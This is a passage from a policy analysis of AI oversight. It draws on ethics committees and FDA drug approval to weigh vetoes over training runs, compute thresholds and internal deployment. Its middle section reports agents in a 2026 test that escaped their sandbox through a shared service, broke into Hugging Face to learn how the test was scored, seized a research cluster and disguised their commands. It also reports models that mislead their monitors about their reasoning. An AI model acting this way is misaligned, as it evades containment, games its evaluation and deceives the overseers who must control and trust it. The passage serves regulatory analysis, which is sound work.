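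Ethics committees approve a detailed plan rather than a result, and an AI overseer could do the same. The plan for a training run could state how much computing power the developer will use, what abilities it expects the model to have, when it will test intermediate versions, and how it will keep the model's agents off the internet. The plan could also state which test results would halt the run. The pathogen policy's duty to stop and report within 24 hours would be appropriate if a model unexpectedly became dangerously capable.

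Someone would have to check that the developer followed the plan. Kutz describes a 2002 drug trial in Texas in which a 47-year-old man died after 22 days of fever, kidney failure and other symptoms. The lead researcher had repeatedly left the trial in the charge of a man who had no licence to practise medicine in the United States. The FDA found that the ethics committee had not supervised the trial adequately. An AI overseer that approved a training plan and then waited for the final report could fail in the same way.

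Control through grants would not work well for AI, because the leading developers pay for training with private money. A veto over training runs would need a law that applies regardless of who pays. The overseer should also be ready before the requirement takes effect, or developers could end up like the tuberculosis researchers, waiting for a decision that nobody can make.

Ethics committees are a less fitting model for protecting people outside the study. Committees most often ask for a better consent form, but a developer cannot get the consent of everyone its AI model might harm. The Common Rule also directs committees, when weighing a study's risks, not to count the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. For a frontier model, those effects are a large part of the danger. Pathogen review is a closer parallel because it considers harm to the public, but its independent reviewers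 have less power than an ethics committee.

Because there are few AI developers, an overseer could examine every large training run, whereas the health department's research-protection office inspects less than 1% of the committees it oversees each year. If the law gave developers only one overseer, they also couldn't shop around for a lenient one. But a refusal would matter far more to an AI developer, which might have spent a year preparing for a single run, than to a university with hundreds of other studies. The overseer would also see too few cases to learn much from its mistakes.

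Expertise may be the hardest part of a research ethics committee for an AI overseer to reproduce. A university committee can replace a member who has a conflict of interest with another scientist. But many of the people who understand frontier training work for a developer, used to work for one or own shares in one. If the overseer excluded them all, it might not understand the plans it was reviewing. It could hire some of them permanently, on condition that they sold their shares and did not return to a developer for several years, but it would have to pay them enough to accept those terms.

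## Drug approval and the cost of saying no

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids part of that staffing problem by employing its own scientists and charging drug companies fees that help pay them. It also holds the strongest ordinary form of veto. Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the company has proved to the agency that the drug is safe and effective. Congress completed this arrangement in 1962, so researchers have had six decades to count the victims of drugs the FDA approved too easily and to estimate what patients lost when it delayed good ones.

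### From the first trial to withdrawal

Before testing a drug in people, a company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA can therefore block a trial at this stage, but the company does not need its approval to start. The main exception is research on patients who cannot give consent, such as some trials of emergency treatments, which needs the agency's written permission under another section of the Code.

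Some commenters on these rules wanted most holds to take effect only after the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA defended the existing procedure, saying that its reviewers have little time before a trial starts and that a company can change a trial significantly once it is under way.

Trials usually begin with a few dozen people and expand to several hundred or several thousand. The company then applies to sell the drug and must present "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which normally means comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. This standard made applications far longer. Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for one new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic ten years later.

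The FDA can attach conditions to an approval, such as warnings, limits on distribution or a further trial. The company must report side effects promptly, and the agency can demand new warnings or seek the drug's withdrawal.

| Step | What the company supplies | If the FDA does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on people | Earlier test results and a trial plan | The trial may begin after 30 days |
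| Trial without patients' consent | The same, in a separate application | The trial cannot begin |
| Sale of a new drug | Proof of safety and effectiveness | The company cannot sell it |
| Continued sale | Reports of side effects | Sales continue |

Drug approval can take a long time even when the law sets a deadline. Congress gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a generic, a cheaper copy of a drug whose patent has expired, but set no consequence for missing the deadline. Mulligan reports in *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) that the median wait rose from 32 months in 2012 to 42 months in 2015, even though generic makers had begun paying fees for faster reviews.

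### What the 1962 law cost

Frances Kelsey's resistance to thalidomide helped bring about the 1962 law, but the law might not have stopped the drug. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), Kelsey's supervisors gave her the file, only her second, because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. A Cato Institute essay by Hooper and Henderson (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think even the trials required after 1962 would have missed the danger. Few laboratories used the strain of rodent that would have revealed it, and a typical application covered too few newborns to expose a rare defect.

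If those researchers are right, delay protected American babies more than testing did. Kelsey withheld approval until evidence arrived from countries where the drug was on sale. An AI overseer could also learn from other countries, but only if one of them allowed the model's release first.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's cost in 1973. Peltzman calculated from earlier market trends that companies would have introduced about 41 drugs with new active ingredients a year without the law, compared with the 16 they did introduce. Peltzman then examined whether the missing drugs would have been any good. If doctors had been falling for useless drugs before 1962, Peltzman reasoned, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they learned the truth. But demand four years after launch was much the same as at the start.

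Peltzman concluded that the law saved consumers only about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. Seidman reports that Peltzman estimated losses of $300 million to $400 million from fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was comparable to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

This estimate depends on doctors finding out which drugs work. If many never do, a useless drug keeps selling and Peltzman's method counts it as valuable. Senator Gaylord Nelson raised a similar objection at hearings in 1973, citing a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should hardly use it. FDA officials added that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, and that the number of *important* new drugs had stayed fairly steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's judgment of importance was subjective and that an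 unpublished version of its list did show a significant shift. On safety, Peltzman was more cautious than some later admirers, and thought the safest conclusion was that the law had neither prevented much harm nor held back any extraordinary treatment.

The pharmacologist William Wardell had more influence on the FDA because he could name drugs that British patients had and Americans lacked. FDA staff told Seidman that one official had been able to block any heart drug, and that this official distrusted whatever companies said and thought the market already had enough drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Managers then removed some bottlenecks, and by 1974 Wardell thought the FDA had improved markedly.

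That official and Kelsey had similar power and a similar distrust of companies. An AI overseer would need to let colleagues re-examine a long refusal without letting the developer wear down a reviewer who is right.

People who cannot get a product may also turn to something worse. Mulligan argues that any estimate of the cost of delay should include the potentially unsafe remedies that people used, outside the FDA's control, before the agency authorised the Covid-19 vaccines. If an overseer blocks an AI model with strong safeguards, some would-be users may choose one with weaker safeguards.

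### Faster reviews and Vioxx

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing new drugs. In return, the agency agreed to try to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If the FDA missed a target, the company still could not sell the drug until the agency approved it.

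Earlier access to drugs can save lives. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimate that the FDA's faster reviews saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years.

Vioxx may have reversed that result. Merck began selling the arthritis drug in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Reports to the FDA from patients, doctors and companies pointed to about 1,350 deaths. Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, based on a comparison of Vioxx patients with people taking similar painkillers in a large Californian health plan. About 44% of such attacks are fatal, which implies at least 38,000 deaths. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, the total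 was more than 600,000 years, about twice the highest estimate of what faster reviews had saved.

An FDA official, Sandra Kweder, dismissed the estimated deaths as the product of a model built on assumptions. A slower review might also not have kept Vioxx off the market, so it is probably unfair to blame the 1992 reform for all of those deaths. But the gap between the two counts matters for any overseer that relies on incident reports. A company that falls for a well-written fraudulent email has no more reason to suspect a particular AI model than a doctor has to suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient has a heart attack.

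Deadlines may also affect the quality of decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA decisions clustered just before deadlines, and they linked those late approvals to more safety problems after the drugs went on sale. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, dispute this. Difficult applications may take longest, so the safety problems may come from the drugs rather than the deadlines.

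A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) offers some evidence against that explanation. It examines surges in approvals, including one every December, and finds that drugs approved during them had more adverse effects. Those drugs were no more novel than others, and the difference in adverse effects remained after the researchers controlled for disease, market size and priority status. Hurried reviewers seem to make worse decisions, although this evidence is observational.

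### Aducanumab

The FDA can ask an outside committee of experts to vote publicly before a difficult decision, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency acted in line with 88% of the votes. It eventually approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported. It also approved a third of those they opposed, typically about two years after the vote, when new evidence may have been available.

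The advice may have changed few decisions despite this agreement. Advisers may be good at predicting what the agency will do, and the agency chooses when to ask them. It held 50 advisory meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how the choice of question can matter too. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) recounts that the drug's maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials of the same design in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. Six months later Biogen announced that one had succeeded. In that trial, patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. About 35% of high-dose patients had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms.

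In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on different grounds.

The FDA used "accelerated approval", which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that may predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked the committee whether this was a suitable surrogate. The drug had removed about as much amyloid in the failed trial as in the successful one, which was a good reason to doubt the surrogate. Biogen had up to nine years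 to complete another trial to confirm the benefit.

On the day of the approval, the FDA's Billy Dunn wrote to the chairman of the committee that its input had been "invaluable" (Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*). Three of the committee's members resigned. Congressional investigators later found that the FDA had dismissed an unfavourable review by its own statisticians. Fortune (2022) reported that the investigators also counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and Biogen in 12 months, and that the agency's records were too poor to show whether there had been more.

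Biogen gained little from the approval. The Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai and other health systems declined to offer the drug, which initially cost $56,000 a year. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. *Conventional Versus New Treatment* notes that European and Japanese regulators refused approval. Biogen's study of the drug's use in ordinary practice had enrolled 29 people when the company ended it.

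The case was unusual but not unique. The health department's inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, all of which the FDA had granted despite objections from its reviewers or advisers (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*). Two of those drugs have left the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third, eteplirsen, is late, according to Policy & Medicine (2025). The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when an internal council must advise on such applications. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation lapsed in May 2026.

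One lesson for an AI overseer is that its advisers should be able to add their own questions to the ones it asks them. If they can comment only on the evidence put to them, they may never address the deciding issue. An overseer that changes its grounds for approval should also have to consult them again.

### Who gets the blame

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising an approval had been too frequent to count. Seidman gives a plausible reason, which is that a drug's injuries are usually more dramatic and easier to trace than its benefits. An official who thinks about the next hearing will therefore ask for one more study. In the earlier expected-loss calculation, such an official treats the loss from wrongly blocking a safe product as close to zero.

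FDA officials have also used outside advice to share the blame. Seidman quotes one as saying that the agency was really seeking "a means of widening the base of decision-making".

But pressure can also favour approval. Companies talk to reviewers constantly, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told senators that industry's pressure was 1,000 times greater than that of consumer groups. Patient groups can also press for approval, as the Alzheimer's Association did when it campaigned hard for access to aducanumab on behalf of people who knew what they stood to lose. The bias towards refusal is probably strongest when the people a product would help do not yet know they would benefit. This is true of many uses of a new AI model, although its developer would certainly press for approval.

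Without the FDA's veto, much of the evidence about good drugs would not exist, which is a better argument for the veto than the number of bad drugs it has stopped. A company has little reason to pay for a large trial that might discredit its drug if competitors can sell theirs without one. Patients cannot judge a drug for themselves, and doctors rely heavily on what its maker tells them. Before 1962, much of the evidence in applications amounted to testimonials. Seidman adds that companies made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in the less regulated markets of Latin America than in the United States.

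A strict standard can also help the company that meets it. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, met all its main goals in a large trial and won full approval in July 2023. Medicare's rules allowed wider coverage for drugs with full approval than for those with accelerated approval. Aducanumab had also been approved, but hospitals and insurers did not trust the regulator's judgment. A veto creates trust only if the overseer is willing to use it when patients, politicians and the company all want approval.

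### What AI lacks

Drug regulators can usually agree with a company on what a trial should measure, such as survival or the size of a tumour. The FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, *Certified Safe* notes, and each has a stated medical purpose to test it against. A frontier model has no single purpose. Many AI safety tests are surrogate endpoints. A model's score on a set of hacking puzzles may predict the damage it could do to a real company, but the link could be as weak as the one between amyloid and memory. *Certified Safe* favours seriously considering an approval system for frontier AI but sets out several steps for governments to take first.

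A drug also contains the same ingredient five years after approval as it did in the trial, but AI developers retrain their models, connect them to new tools and let them work for longer without supervision. Any of these changes could make an earlier test result obsolete, so an approval would have to specify which changes need a fresh review. If every small update needed one, the overseer would soon have a backlog like the one for generic drugs.

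Clinical trials limit harm by limiting the number of patients, because one person's side effects do not normally spread to anyone else. An AI model with only 100 users could still attack an outsider's network. Comparison groups are also harder to find for AI, because a cyberattack on one organisation can change how all the others defend themselves.

Developers already run something like a drug trial when they give a model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing and OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. But if the developer chooses its own testers, decides what to record and declares the test a success, the process is closer to drug testing before 1962 than to a modern trial. At that time, Richardson-Merrell could hand out thalidomide for "investigational" use with virtually no government supervision, and doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that it was experimental.

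Staged access would be more like a modern trial if the developer first filed a plan stating what it would measure, which results would end the test and how quickly it would report those results. The overseer could follow the FDA in allowing limited access to begin after 30 days unless it objects, while requiring its explicit approval for general release.

The choice of testers would need particular care. Drug companies try to recruit patients who have the disease, whereas AI developers tend to start with customers they trust. Hospitals, banks and security firms can show how useful a model is and how often it makes mistakes, but they will reveal little about what a criminal would do with it. The overseer would have to pay skilled people to act as criminals and give them enough time to become good at it.

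## Training runs and use inside the company

Releasing a model to a few customers at a time protects the public only if the model cannot cause harm before release. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

### How the attack developed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the first sign of trouble came on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared service they used to download software. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work alone and offline. Other agents began leaving messages there too, and on May 26 an agent used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The managers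 who handled the outage did not know how significant the messages were, and testing resumed.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models were capable of. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck had set up a new message board by July 8. They regained access to the internet and looked for ways to cheat, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. By July 19 they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

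OpenAI's account of how it learned of the attack differs from California's. The company says its own security alert on July 19 started an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face a day later. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, shut it down and announced it.

The agents were more dangerous inside OpenAI than the same models would have been when used by customers. OpenAI had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and warns staff of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that ChatGPT's built-in instructions and controls can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

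### METR's investigation and California's lawsuit

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their reasoning shows they expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for this, so the attack gained them nothing.

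The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their work. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they disguised some of their commands. The disguises were small, but an auditor who arrives months later may have to rely on records that the agents have altered.

OpenAI set the period METR investigated and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own network and the way its staff responded. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says that any important removal is noted there. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that, while drafting, it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An overseer with a legal right of entry would not have that worry. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such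 an incident could take weeks or months.

California's lawsuit could address the questions METR left out, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents. The attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable, since OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people lost. If a court treated each of the 1,200 agents as a separate violation, the penalty would be $3 million, a very small sum for OpenAI. The court-ordered changes the state seeks to OpenAI's practices could matter much more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has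 found.

California had to rely on general business law because its AI law did not cover the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law requires developers to report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

### Which power could have prevented it

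A veto over the start of training would probably have failed. The overseer would have seen a plan for a model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so its size would not have stood out. A sharp reviewer might have objected to the shared download service. But OpenAI had tested that setup itself, and the agents got through it by combining flaws that nobody knew about.

The best opportunity for an outside veto came in early July, when OpenAI restarted its tests after the outage. If the restart had needed an outsider's approval, someone would have had to explain why agents that were supposed to work alone had crashed a shared service. The overseer would also have needed the right to question the team that saw the messages in May, because the managers handling the outage knew little about them.

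Binding review could also have worked if OpenAI had been required to report the May incidents, because the overseer could then have ordered it to extend its monitoring to every test. An emergency order after July 19 would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Advice might have been enough, since OpenAI has now adopted the monitoring voluntarily, but the company had already "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An audit in June could have found that the monitoring did not cover these tests, but someone would still have had to make OpenAI fix the gap.

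### Counting the operations in a training run

Any veto over training needs a rule for which runs it covers. Most laws and proposals use a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a duty applies. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The three American state laws use 10²⁶.

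A developer can estimate the figure from the model's design or from its use of chips, according to the law firm BCLP. For the first method, a common approximation for a standard language model is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

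which is just under the European threshold. Because the law counts all training together, another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning would take the same model over it.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the training run. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. The chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach a total of 10²⁵ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. To reach 10²⁶ in the same time, the developer would need 100,000 chips.

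The advantage of this measure is that the developer knows it before training begins. Epoch AI, a research group, considers it a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more computation tend to score higher on tests. But a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models. Epoch's rough estimate for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024 and has since surpassed, is 1.6 × 10²⁵. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, too many for an overseer to examine closely. The European Commission can change the threshold, but would need to do so often.

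A threshold can also miss dangerous models. If better algorithms halved the computation needed every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years and fall below the European threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that further training of a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, and cites the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Limits on computation might slow improvements in algorithms, since researchers need chips to test ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

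The thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses once it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no threshold regime that imposes a duty based on that computation. The agents that drove the July attack used an exceptional amount of computation to reason about their tasks, none of which would have counted toward a threshold.

Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must talk to an overseer, but a poor reason to refuse a particular run.

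### What an overseer can judge before training

People who want a veto at the start of a training run can point to May 2026, when agents got onto the internet during training. They can also point to theft of the weights, which is irreversible and becomes possible as soon as the developer saves a first copy. Stopping a run also gets harder as it goes on, because the developer has spent the money, promised the product and told its staff to build on it.

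However, developers do sometimes stop at a late stage. OpenAI has put its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs have produced more evidence that its models behave as intended, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic says that it delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Both companies did this voluntarily.

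The main objection to an early veto is that the overseer has no model to test. OpenAI's smaller training runs partly solve this problem, because they can provide evidence about a larger run. But OpenAI also found that agents probed the limits of their environment more often as training went on, in a run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. An overseer who had tested an early copy would have seen less of this probing.

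An overseer can check containment before a run starts, without predicting what the model will be able to do. The overseer can check who is able to copy the weights, whether the agents' computers share any services, and whether monitoring covers every agent that can run code. A veto at this stage therefore makes most sense as a power to refuse a run because the developer could not contain or protect the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

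### Notice, licences, pauses and suspension

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually learn early because they have to reserve chips in advance, according to the law's preamble in the text published by Mishcon de Reya. A developer may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject that argument. But the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before training.

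A licence gives the overseer more control because the overseer must approve the company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier models, and that access to the latest chips could depend on taking part. It also proposes risk assessments before large runs. Few companies would need a licence, and the overseer could judge them on their record. But a company's licence gives little information about its next model. Revoking it would also stop all of the company's frontier training, a penalty so severe that officials might hesitate to use it.

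The third design makes the developer pause at agreed points and show evidence before going on, similar to the "hold points" nuclear regulators use during construction. A training plan could set hold points before agents first get tools, before a test with weakened safeguards, and before staff throughout the company can use the model. The developer would also have to stop after any escape and get approval to restart.

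Emergency suspension is for situations the plan does not cover, but it is hard for a government to act fast enough. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An official who has to read the file, consult a lawyer and sign an order will take longer than that. The developer's own staff therefore need to stop the activity first, and the overseer's order is more useful for keeping it from restarting too soon.

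| Design | What the overseer judges | If the overseer says nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a run | Whether the run needs attention | Training continues | Nobody has to wait |
| Licence for the developer | The company's security, staff and record | An unlicensed company cannot train | It says little about a particular model |
| Pauses at set points | Test results and containment so far | The run waits | The overseer needs staff available throughout |
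| Emergency suspension | Evidence of immediate danger | Training continues | Someone has to notice the danger in time |

If the overseer has too few staff, pauses will be expensive, because a large cluster of chips may sit idle while the developer waits. A short deadline for the overseer would limit that cost, but it would let some runs continue unexamined, as with share offerings. Developers could reduce the problem by submitting evidence before each pause.

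### From licensing proposals to a ban

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. That May, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI development above some level of capability. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included licensing in a framework they published in September. Congress passed none of these proposals.

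The two senators' 2025 bill was milder. It would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about an advanced model before deploying it. Officials would then recommend a permanent oversight system, which might include licences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on advanced AI, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but regrets that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use.

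The strongest current proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

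The pause would impose an approval requirement on the whole industry before anyone could grant approval. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens have been in a similar position since 2025. Congress could reduce the disruption by setting a date for the agency to open and allowing limited safety research in the meantime. But someone who thinks the next training run might be catastrophic would see a long wait as the purpose of the bill.

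The bill's definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. The summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which models on sale in late 2026 arguably do already, depending on which humans and tasks one chooses. The announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". It also lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those to be banned, whereas under the summary the agency would supervise the removal of that ability. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, and its support was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A developer could not tell from the two descriptions whether it would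 have to destroy its present models or only stop building better ones.

### Models that never leave the company

Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, predicted that developers would use their most advanced systems internally first and might increasingly withhold them from the public to gain an advantage. The second prediction now looks plausible too, but because of safety concerns. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Mills reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new ones.

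Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how developers often remove safeguards for their own staff and may let a model read confidential code, run programs and start further training. The paper cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. A flaw in such a model could carry over into the next one. Outsiders would see no sign of trouble, because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers with access.

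Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three people who investigated the July attack, objects that rules tied to release may miss most of the risk. Such rules could even increase the risk. If an overseer vetoed a release but had no power over internal use, the developer could still use the model to design its successor, and fewer outsiders would be looking for faults.

Existing laws deal with internal use mainly through paperwork. Kwon and Casper note that the summaries California and New York require need not include the underlying test data. Neither law defines "extensively", a word that helps determine which internal use is covered. The EU's rules seem to cover models that a company puts into service for itself, with an exception for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow no enforcement until a model is released. To make the reports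 more useful, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that they cover a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, its safeguards and who is responsible for it.

OpenAI has gone further with Astra, the system behind its August pause. Before the model is used more widely inside the company, it must pass an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Lehane (2026) announced this on September 9 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which also called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". This is a real change, since OpenAI had no such requirement three years earlier, and the company accepts that such standards might slow its own progress. But the statement leaves open who would decide that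 a model had failed and order the stop, a decision that OpenAI makes itself for Astra.

### Choosing the point for a veto

In the earlier expected-loss example, a veto was better than later review if the loss from waiting was less than *pHd*(1 − *r*). The same formula helps to compare a veto at the start of training with one before internal use. The values of *d* and *r* below are again illustrative.

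| Point of decision | Expected harm, *pH* | Share of dangers detected, *d* | Share of harm still avoidable later, *r* | *pHd*(1 − *r*) | Cost of waiting, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Before internal use | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

At the start of a training run, the overseer can detect little and will get another chance later, so a veto isn't worth the delay. Before internal use, the overseer has a model to test and less opportunity to correct a mistake afterwards. Containment is an exception to the first row, because a competent inspector can detect poor security before training and nobody can reverse a theft.

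"Internal use" has to be defined to include early testing, though, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. A check before wider use, like the one for Astra, would not by itself have stopped them. The veto should apply before agents from a highly capable model first run code with weakened safeguards or on computers that could reach a network, whether the developer calls the activity training, testing or use. Tests on fully isolated computers could go ahead without approval, since the overseer needs their results.

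Internal models also change too often for an overseer to approve every new version. The overseer could instead approve which tools the agents may use, which networks they can reach, how many may run at once and what monitoring must cover them. The developer could update the model freely within those limits unless new tests showed a marked rise in dangerous abilities. It would need fresh approval to widen the limits.

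Such a veto would slow research, including safety research, because developers now do so much of their work with their own models. OpenAI dealt with this after the July attack by moving safety projects to its new, more secure systems first, and an overseer could give safety projects the same priority. The veto would also lose some of its advantage if the tests became unreliable. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An overseer that could no longer trust a model's good behaviour in tests would have to base its approval on what the model could reach and damage if it misbehaved, and refuse permissions whose consequences the developer could not contain.

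## Government control over public deployment today

In 2026 the US government began to take part in developers' decisions about whether to sell their models. No federal law requires developers to get permission before launching a frontier model, but in June the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market three days after their launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model because White House officials asked it to. China and the European Union, by contrast, have laws that give them powers over AI models.

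### Voluntary tests and the June order

Federal testing of frontier models began under President Joe Biden, by agreement with the developers. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that officials said they had renegotiated the Biden-era terms. These agreements let CAISI test a model and tell the developer what it found, but the developer could still release the model regardless of the findings.

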